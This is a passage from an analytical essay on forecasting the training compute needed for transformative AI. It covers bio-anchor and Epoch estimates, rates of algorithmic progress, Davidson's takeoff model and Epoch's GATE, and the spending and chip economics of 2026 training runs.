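L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text, which training cannot remove, so L − E is the error that a better model could avoid. L − E is also the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets when trying to tell the model's text from a person's.

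To be 90% sure, an ideal judge needs on average about 1.76/(L − E) tokens. People need about 53 times as many, according to a staff poll in Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*. Suppose the model has to stay convincing to people for the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens. An ideal judge would need 5,600/53, or about 106 tokens, so L − E must fall to 1.76/106, or about 0.017. With Epoch's constants, that takes about 10³¹ FLOP.

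This answer is extremely sensitive to the length of text required. When developers divide C operations optimally between parameters and data, L − E falls in proportion to C^(−0.154). Staying convincing for ten times as long therefore takes 10^(1/0.154), or about three million, times as much compute. Epoch's poll gave a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required length, which alone spreads the answer over 13 orders of magnitude.

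The middle of that range, about 21,000 tokens, gives 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Because the method produces an upper limit, Epoch then moves every estimate closer to 10²⁵ by multiplying the distance between the exponents by 5/7. That turns 5 × 10³⁴ into about 10³².

Barnett and Besiroglu think the main advantage of their method is that it is open to experiment. Researchers could measure the slowdown factor by timing how quickly people spot machine-written text as it appears word by word. They could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare its estimate with the compute it actually took to master those games.

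### Why the estimates are so far apart

Kokotajlo has used a median of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the 10³⁶ FLOP that is the best guess in Davidson's simulation model. According to the LessWrong post *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, Kokotajlo replaced the anchors in Cotra's framework with his own estimate and kept the rest. Cotra's method gives roughly the same number with a one-second horizon, since 10³¹ divided by 32 is about 3 × 10²⁹.

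Other estimates fall in between. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* estimates that training transformative AI would take about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. A comment on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* puts the requirement between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and treats 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a hard upper limit.

Most of the spread comes from a few quantities that nobody has measured. Cotra's horizons range from one second to a billion seconds, and because the compute requirement is proportional to the horizon, this range alone accounts for nine orders of magnitude. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed, the requirement rises about 60-fold, because a larger model also needs more data. Epoch's method avoids both of these inputs but depends on how long a model must pass for an expert,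 which is no easier to know. The two methods' middle values, 3 × 10³⁴ and 5 × 10³⁴, are close, but with inputs this uncertain their agreement is only weak confirmation.

### How fast algorithms improve

Each of these requirements is based on the algorithms of a particular year. To calculate the physical FLOP a developer would need today, one has to estimate how fast algorithms have improved since then.

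Cotra based the rate of algorithmic progress mainly on image recognition, where the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered the rate to about 1.3-fold a year, partly because researchers cannot optimise directly for a transformative task that no model yet performs.

Estimates for language models are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a two- to sixfold gain a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates threefold from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Eli's estimates in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* go up to 6.3-fold, counting gains from the later stages of training.

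Researchers usually measure the rate by choosing a level of ability and tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's opinion piece *The least understood driver of AI progress* says this implies a two- to fivefold gain a year. But few models have both a known training compute and comparable test scores, and published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The piece's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead held compute fixed and measured the gain in ability, but still found yearly gains that differed by a factor of 16.

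The highest figures describe how fast developers catch up with an existing model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year. A critic on LessWrong objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up can also involve training a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The developer of the first transformative model will have no better model to copy, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the training compute needed for transformative AI falls.

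Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate concerns the compute needed to run models, so the pooled rate is only a rough guide to how fast the compute needed to train them falls.

### Converting a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP

If algorithms improve r-fold a year, a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms falls by year t to

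10³⁶ / r^(t − 2020)

The table applies this formula at several rates. The last two columns assume that the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, whether or not anyone could pay for it.

| Yearly improvement | Needed in 2026 | Needed in 2030 | Needed in 2035 | Year the largest run is big enough | Size of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 2 × 10³⁵ | 7 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁴ | 2037 | 10³⁴ |
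| 1.5-fold (Tadepalli, low) | 8 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³³ | 2035 | 2 × 10³³ |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 4 × 10³³ | 10³² | 10³⁰ | 2032 | 10³¹ |
| 7.5-fold (Tadepalli, high) | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²² | 2029 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's opinion piece) | 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ | 10²¹ | 2028 | 10²⁸ |

Every row starts from the same 2020 requirement, but the first run that meets it takes 10³⁴ FLOP in the first row and 10²⁸ in the last, a million-fold difference. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute transformative AI would have needed in 2020 could therefore still be unable to predict the size of the first sufficient run.

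The fastest rates cannot hold for long, so Epoch's interactive model caps the total gain, with a middle value of about five orders of magnitude beyond 2023.

### If progress depends on scale

The conversion assumes that algorithms improve over time by the same factor for every size of run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years. Together, the innovations they tested made training less than ten times more efficient at small scale. An earlier study had estimated that models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

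Two changes, unlike the others, saved proportionally more compute in larger runs. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The other was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Projecting their results to the scale of 2023 models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

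Much of the apparently steady invention may therefore be a few old ideas producing larger gains as runs get bigger. That affects the conversion in two ways. Cotra's requirement already assumes transformers, so gains measured against LSTMs do not reduce it. If the switch from LSTMs accounts for 352-fold of the 3,360-fold gain, less than tenfold remains, far less than a rate of 2.5-fold a year or more would produce over a similar number of years. And if the gains appear only when runs grow, slower growth in training compute would also slow the fall in the requirement. The last two columns of the table treat compute growth and the fall in the requirement as independent.

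The experiments are limited because the largest model had 29 million parameters and the projection to 2023 spans about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better training data, which Epoch's opinion piece argues accounts for most of the recent gains. Models' abilities kept improving during a recent year when training compute hardly grew, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

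### Evidence from 2026 models

The largest 2026 model took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The compute needed to match it with 2020 algorithms depends on how fast algorithms have improved since then. It equals the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP if they improved 1.5-fold a year, Kokotajlo's 3 × 10²⁹ at 2.6-fold, and the short-horizon median of 10³¹ at 4.6-fold. Reaching the medium-horizon median would require improvement of about 18-fold a year.

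World output is still growing at about 3% a year, even though developers have passed the lifetime anchor's median on almost any recent estimate of algorithmic progress. That anchor therefore now looks too low, unless the effect on growth is delayed. The same reasoning applies to Kokotajlo's figure and the short-horizon median only if algorithmic progress has been fast. Cotra gave less weight to levels of compute that companies had already reached. Repeating that adjustment now would remove much more of the low end than it did in 2020.

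The abilities of these models are evidence against the high estimates. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Globaia reports that this length rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Cotra's horizon is a different measure, of how long it takes to get feedback during training. But language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, so if they can complete work that takes people two days, skills do carry over from short tasks to long ones, as the lower estimates assume. The long-horizon hypothesis, with its median of 10³⁸, requires that skills not carry over in this way. METR's tasks are in software and research, so its results are weak evidence about jobs that involve physical work or dealing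 with people over many months.

### What forecasters have revised

Cotra's original forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s. According to Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra had moved the date to about 2040 by 2022. Alexander argues that the main mistake was in estimating the rate of algorithmic progress, the part of the model that Cotra had spent the least time on. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and better algorithms contributing a further threefold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's later version of the model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

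Epoch also raised its assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress in October 2023. Its interactive model had given a median date of 2036, and now gives 2029. These dates mark when enough effective compute becomes available, so they are no more reliable than the estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs.

### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky objects to the anchors because he thinks nobody can get a good number by averaging guesses about something they do not understand. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* similarly argues that how much computation nematodes performed has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build an intelligent machine, so a method that relies on it should also be distrusted elsewhere. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes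 the forecast. This defends the average but gives no independent support for the plausible anchor. When Roodman reviewed a draft of the anchors report in 2020, his main criticism was of its "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*).

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, but Cotra told Filan that data or training environments could run short instead. Repeating evolution, for instance, would require simulating the creatures' environment. A discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* suggests that the cost of this simulation might fall more slowly than the cost of training.

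Inference compute can also replace some training compute. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. It attributes much of the recent progress to reasoning models. A commenter replied that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person. If so, long thinking reduces the training compute needed to show that an AI can do a task more than it reduces the training compute needed to use that AI across the economy.

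The last difficulty is that Cotra defined "transformative" by economic growth, but the calculation does not model growth. Epoch's version uses the ability to write convincing scientific papers as its test and assumes that cheap scientific work would greatly speed up growth.

Forecasters do not seem to equate meeting a compute requirement with producing such growth. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, entered predictions about spending and algorithms from a 2022 tournament into Epoch's model. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with inputs from superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and 65% with inputs from experts. But when asked directly whether world output would rise more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance and the experts 16%. They may have thought Epoch's compute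 requirement too low, or they may have expected AI to meet it without raising growth that far.

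## Simulation models that join training compute to world output

Two simulation models cover both the training of a capable enough AI and its effect on economic growth, which are usually studied separately. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) describes the Full Takeoff Model, and Epoch AI released GATE in 2025. In both models, money funds chips and research, chips are used for training runs, training runs lead to automation, and automation raises world output, part of which pays for more chips. Users can run either model to see how large the biggest training run is when world growth passes 30%, but the answer depends heavily on a number they have to supply.

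### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

At each step the model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software means the efficiency of training algorithms relative to those of 2020. The model then converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber interpreting what they see. The model counts a task as one AI could automate if firms could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task.

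Davidson's best guess, which draws on Cotra's biological anchors, is that AI could do all cognitive tasks after a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He estimates that it could do 20% of them after a run of 10³² FLOP.

The evidence for that gap is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might separate 20% from 100%, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and IQ suggests about two orders of magnitude. If the hardest tasks need training in which feedback takes months to arrive, the gap would be more than five. Davidson thinks anything from one to eight is possible.

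*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out a model in which AI speeds up its own development. The model has three production functions, for goods and services, chip research and software research. In each, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute rises, while the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks. Some tasks always need machines and equipment. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, though they would speed up chip research about a hundredfold.

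The model assumes a path for investment rather than calculating how much companies would want to invest. Companies "wake up" to AI's potential once it could automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Spending on the largest training run then roughly triples each year until that run uses a large share of the world's AI chips. After that, spending doubles about every three years, up to a limit of about 1% of world output.

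### From eight years to three

Davidson calls the period between the 20% and 100% marks "takeoff", and his main result is an estimate of how long it lasts. He first assumes that AI does no research and people merely invest more. The effective compute of the largest run would then grow about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold a year once companies had no more chips to divert to it. This averages about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years to cross.

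The full simulation includes bottlenecks that this division ignores, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. Letting AI automate research and production then shortens it to about five.

The three-year figure comes from 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The gap cannot be wide when the requirement for full automation is low, so the median gap in these simulations is 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four. The smaller gap shortens takeoff to about four years. In some simulations, research is also easier to automate than other work, which lowers the median takeoff to about three years. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

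Davidson's own estimate has the same median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model leaves out both sudden jumps in ability and many practical delays.

### When growth passes 30% in Davidson's model

World output affects training through the money spent on it. If world growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run also grows four percentage points faster. The table converts the median doubling times in Davidson's simulations into annual growth rates.

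| Years before full automation | World output | FLOP per dollar | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 25% | 27% |
| 5 | 9% | 29% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 78% | 78% |
| 1 | 170% | 900% | 3,100% |

World growth therefore passes 30% a little over two years before full automation. Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high, because the model has no delay between developing an AI and using it.

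Weaker AI could help pay for stronger AI by making the world richer, or make training cheaper by improving chips and algorithms. In the table, higher output growth accounts for only about a quarter of the speed-up in these three quantities between ten years and two years before full automation. Cheaper chips and better software account for the rest.

The same simulations give a rough size for the training run. AI reaches the 20% mark 2.9 years before full automation, so growth passes 30% within about a year of that mark. With the best-guess settings, the 20% mark takes 10³² effective FLOP. If the largest run then grows three- to tenfold in a year, growth passes 30% at between 3 × 10³² and 10³³ effective FLOP. The median date for full automation is 2043, so growth would pass 30% around 2041, when software in the simulations is about 300 times as efficient as in 2020. The run would then take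 between 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁰ physical FLOP.

That is close to what the few Metaculus forecasters expected in mid-2026, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. The estimate combines medians from different simulations, so it could easily be off by a factor of ten. It also assumes that algorithms for training such an AI improve slowly, doubling in efficiency about every two and a half years at first. If their efficiency instead grew 2.5-fold every year and the run reached the same effective compute in 2030, it would take only 3 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ physical FLOP.

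### How GATE works

Epoch AI's model calculates how fast investment would grow, which Davidson had to assume. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each task. The third calculates output and divides it between consumption and new investment.

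The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log S) / (log T − log S)

T is the effective compute at which AI can do every task, and S is the level at which AI starts to take over new tasks. Below S, the share stays at 10%, which represents work that computers already do. By default, T is about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, again based on Cotra's anchors, and S is about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in C between S and T adds 15 percentage points to the share.

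C is larger than the training run itself because extra inference compute can substitute for some training. In GATE, a hundred times as much inference compute has the same effect as ten times as much training. The default limit is 100,000 times as much inference, which lets a run count as about 316 times its actual size. AI therefore starts to automate new tasks after a run of about 10²⁸ effective FLOP.

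Longer thinking makes each digital worker more expensive, so a larger training run can save money even on tasks that a smaller one could do. Even without longer thinking, a digital worker doing the hardest task uses about 10²⁴ FLOP a year, roughly thirty times the estimate for the human brain.

In GATE, an imaginary planner takes the place of companies and markets. The planner knows in advance how automation will go. It divides each year's output among consumption, chips, chip research, software research and other equipment, and divides computing time between training and running AI. A solver searches for the plan that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time, discounting the future by about 5% a year.

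In GATE, expanding chip production quickly is very expensive because factories and specialised machinery take years to build. The model starts with AI investment of $200 billion a year. Under its default cost formula, raising chip spending 125-fold in the first year, to $25 trillion, would buy only about four times as many new chips.

All growth in GATE comes from more workers, human or digital, and more equipment. The model assumes that technology outside AI does not improve, so it leaves out any speedup AI might bring to research in medicine, energy or manufacturing. *GATE* acknowledges that this omission could make its growth estimates too low.

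### Growth in GATE

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the default simulation may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. For growth to exceed 30% a year, AI must be able to do around 50–70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks from the remaining tasks to hold growth down for longer.

These results depend on how fast automation proceeds as well as on how far it has gone. Suppose AI goes from doing 30% of tasks to doing 50%, at no cost, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With GATE's default bottleneck setting and no extra equipment, output rises by about 74%. Growth would average 32% a year if the change took two years, but less than 6% if it took ten. So there is no fixed share of tasks, and no fixed size of training run, at which growth must pass 30%.

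Because the default simulation grew so fast, Epoch added three frictions that users can switch on:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose a task to AI never move to another one.

When AI can do 40% of tasks, growth with all three is 12% a year, about the pace of the fastest East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30%, but only around when AI can do all tasks.

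GATE's equations give the training run needed for each of these shares. With the default settings, AI can do 50% of tasks after a run of 5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP and 70% after a run of 10³², so growth passes 30% between the two. With the frictions, the run has to approach 10³⁴ effective FLOP for growth to pass 30%. A change in how people invest and switch jobs can therefore raise the required run by two or three orders of magnitude without any change in what AI can do.

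The assumed requirement for full automation matters even more. *GATE* allows values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The table shows the largest training run, in effective FLOP, at which AI can do each share of tasks, with GATE's other settings at their defaults.

| Requirement for full automation | 30% of tasks | 50% of tasks | 70% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
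| 3 × 10³⁶ (default) | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 10³² |
| 10⁴¹ | 9 × 10³¹ | 7 × 10³³ | 5 × 10³⁵ |

If growth always passed 30% at 50–70% automation, the training run needed could be from 2 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10³⁵ effective FLOP. Each tenfold increase in the requirement makes the run needed five to seven times larger.

The table includes a row for 3 × 10³⁴ because the default requirement may mix two baseline years. Cotra's figures are for 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025, and the paper describes no conversion. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, the default should be about a hundred times lower.

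Physical FLOP would be lower than the figures in the table because software keeps improving after 2025. In GATE, it improves by about 70% a year at first, up to a default limit of 10,000-fold in total. The paper cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. GATE doesn't include this constraint, so it may simulate runs that are impossible with existing methods.

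### Tests against events

GATE's default simulation has already failed as a forecast. It calculates that the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 125 times the simulation's starting investment of $200 billion. It also predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely, and the IMF expects only 3.1% for 2026.

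The investment is huge because AI that could do all human work would be worth a large part of the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. A planner who is certain of this outcome will accept enormous waste to reach it sooner, even if most of the money goes to overloaded chip factories.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including fear of regulation or special taxes, doubts about robots, and companies' inability to capture all the benefits. But the frictions in their model do not close the gap. The friction for uncaptured benefits hardly changes the model's 2025 investment, and adding investor uncertainty lowers it only from 24% to about 15% of world output. They admit they do not know the main cause.

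They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That conclusion is hard to accept when the model is wrong by a factor of about a hundred for reasons its makers cannot identify. Investors may be too cautious, but they may also know about obstacles that the model leaves out.

GATE overestimated how fast training runs would grow. That error is weaker evidence about how training compute relates to automation, because nobody has yet trained an AI large enough to test the model's predictions for larger runs. For growth to exceed 20% in 2027, the simulation would need a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP by then. The largest known run of 2026 used nearly 10²⁷ physical FLOP. Even with a tenfold gain from better algorithms since 2025, it would be less than a twentieth the size of the run the simulation needs, and only just reaching the size at which AI starts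 to take over new tasks in the model.

Davidson's model, with its own settings, has predicted growth better. In its code, automation begins at about 10³⁰ effective FLOP. If algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year since 2020, the largest 2026 run was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so the model would predict ordinary growth now. But it underestimated investment. Companies have increased the compute in the largest run about fivefold a year since 2020, whereas the model assumes about fourfold a year, and only after the "wake-up".

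Recent growth is harder to reconcile with lower compute requirements. Under Kokotajlo's settings, full automation requires 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 20% automation requires 3 × 10²⁷. The largest 2026 training run passes the 20% threshold even if algorithms have improved by only 1.3-fold a year. In Davidson's model, growth would by then have risen much of the way to 30%. Actual growth has not risen that much, so either the requirement is higher than Kokotajlo's settings imply, or firms take much longer to adopt AI than the model allows. Estimates of training compute alone could not support this conclusion, because they do not predict how much growth partial automation should bring.

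### What reviewers criticised

Much of the criticism of Davidson's model concerns the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objects to using evidence about how ability varies within one field, because the compute that takes a Go program from beginner to champion has no obvious connection to the difference between the easiest and hardest jobs in an economy. The reviewer finds the comparison between benchmarks more relevant, but thinks it gives a minimum, which Davidson should not have averaged with other estimates. The true gap could then exceed eight orders of magnitude, which would make takeoff slower.

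Another critic found that the model behaves oddly if the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute but the 20% mark stays where it was. The "wake-up" then comes about two and a half years earlier. The code spaces all the marks by the same rule, so widening the gap between 20% and 100% also lowers the marks below 20%. Davidson argues that if tasks are spread out above 20%, they are probably spread out below it too. That is a reasonable guess, but few users of the simulator would know they were making this assumption about AI.

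Practical delays are a problem for both models. The reviewer points out that growth can only keep accelerating towards infinity if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson replies that his definition of automation already allows firms up to a year to adapt, and that delays should be short in AI research and chip production, where no one has to win over customers. His reply is more convincing for progress in AI than for world output, most of which comes from other industries.

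The reviewer also thought that a single new technique, comparable to getting models to reason step by step, might bring full automation within a few years. A model of smooth progress cannot represent such a jump. Reasoning models have since sped up AI's progress on tests but not world growth, so step-by-step reasoning has not brought full automation so far. The faster progress on tests does suggest that AI progress can speed up without a matching increase in training compute.

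The usual method of multiplying software gains by hardware gains may also understate progress, because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale. The reviewer calculates that if this advantage kept growing from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the method would underestimate the gain by a factor of about 150. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that few other innovations have an advantage that grows with scale.

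In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for including limits that technology leaders often ignore. His main criticism was that the model uses a single fixed number for how far human and AI work depend on each other. An AI that now does routine work for an expert may later supervise or replace that expert, and such changes could alter the forecasts considerably. *GATE* acknowledges this limitation.

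Golub also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other reasons why private investment might differ from the planner's choice. The model's friction for research benefits that companies don't capture covers one of these reasons, but it can only lower investment. Golub points out that companies also ignore the harm AI might do, so they may do too much research. He also found the trade-off between training and inference unclear, because the largest models usually cost the most per token and are cheaper overall only if they solve a problem in fewer steps.

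Potlogea and Ho answer sceptics by noting that others find GATE too conservative, because it does not allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly without comparable economic growth. Potlogea and Ho also worry that adding bottlenecks until the results look sensible would mean choosing the answer in advance. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI advises users to rely on GATE for general patterns, because its numbers are far less reliable, and to change the settings slightly when a result looks strange, in case the solver has made an error.

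### What changes when the requirement changes

Davidson ranked the training requirement as the input that most affects the length of takeoff, followed by the gap. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034 and median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

The predicted date of full automation is much less sensitive to these assumptions than the size of training runs is. In another comparison, Davidson raised the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widened the gap from three to six orders of magnitude. This delayed full automation by only 12 years, from 2038 to 2050. The delay is short because AI speeds up research as it takes over more of it, so the last orders of magnitude take less time than the earlier ones. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, the date was 2044, so a thousandfold error in the requirement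 would shift the date by only six years.

The simulations can also reveal effects that are hard to see without them. For example, if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI starts helping with research earlier. This may not hold outside the model, since whatever made the gap wide, such as a shortage of training data for difficult jobs, might also discourage investment and delay automation.

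Neither model can establish that a very large training run is necessary, because both assume that AI cannot do the hardest tasks without one. GATE lets users limit the size of training runs. With its default compute requirement for the hardest tasks, its equations imply that a limit of 10²⁹ effective FLOP would leave AI able to do about 24% of tasks, well short of the 50–70% at which growth passes 30%. If that requirement were 10³³ FLOP, the same limit would let AI do 66% of tasks.

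## How large a training run the world economy can pay for

With GATE's default settings, world economic growth passes 30% a year after a training run of between 5 × 10³⁰ and 10³² effective FLOP. The largest known run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took nearly 10²⁷ physical FLOP. Whether an economy growing at 3% a year could pay for a run thousands of times larger depends on how much of its output it spends on the run and how much computation a dollar buys.

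### Why training compute has grown so fast

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence range of fourfold to sixfold. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips at once, switching to better chips and training for longer.

Most of the growth in training compute came from spending more money. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together these imply that compute grew 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the observed rate. Longer runs explain part of the higher cost, since Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year. The other 2.5-fold comes from using more chips at once, or more expensive ones. These figures cover slightly different periods, so they did not have to match this closely.

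Chip performance per dollar may not keep improving by 49% a year. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The historical average improvement is nearer 30% a year.

Training time will probably stop growing soon. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. A longer run does more computation, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor m each year, the value of a run lasting T years is proportional to

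T / m^T

This is largest when T = 1/ln m. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.35-fold, m is about 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months, matching Epoch's central estimate. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, though it could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. After that, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the best length is under five months.

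### Spending in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

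Very little of this money pays for the largest training run. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and training. In 2024 most of its research and training compute went to experiments, not final training runs. At the prices worked out below, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1 billion, or 2% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

The companies that build the data centres spend far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to make a combined total of as much as $828 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Oracle expects to spend another $90–95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Some of that money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.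 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that worldwide AI investment will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of GWP and equivalent to 3% of US GDP.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a lower figure of 1.4% of US GDP for the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. The figure covers only investment inside the United States and includes only the part of computer purchases that exceeds the 2015–2022 trend.

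### The ceiling on one run

The largest run that an economy can afford is

spending share × GWP × FLOP per dollar

The last quantity can be worked out from a real data centre. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. An H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and training typically uses about 40% of that. Over a working life of four years, each chip performs about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Running costs over that period add only about a tenth to the cost of building the data centre, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts them at $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion to build.

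OpenAI's spending implies a similar amount of compute per dollar. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it averaged one million over the year, it got about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double these FLOP-per-dollar figures.

World output was about $118 trillion in 2025, so 1% of it would buy about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used in the largest known training run.

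This calculation assumes that a developer can rent chips for the length of a run, but someone has to buy them first. Completing 10³⁰ FLOP in nine months would take about 106 million H100-equivalents, which would cost $5.3 trillion at New Carlisle's prices. Chip makers had sold only about 20 million by the end of 2025. A developer could therefore spend 1% of GWP on a single run only if hardware worth several percent of GWP already existed and other customers paid to use it for the rest of its life.

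The calculation also assumes that a larger order doesn't raise the price. In early 2026, demand from AI developers pushed up the hourly price of renting AI chips by about 30%, even though the chips were improving.

### How much anyone would spend

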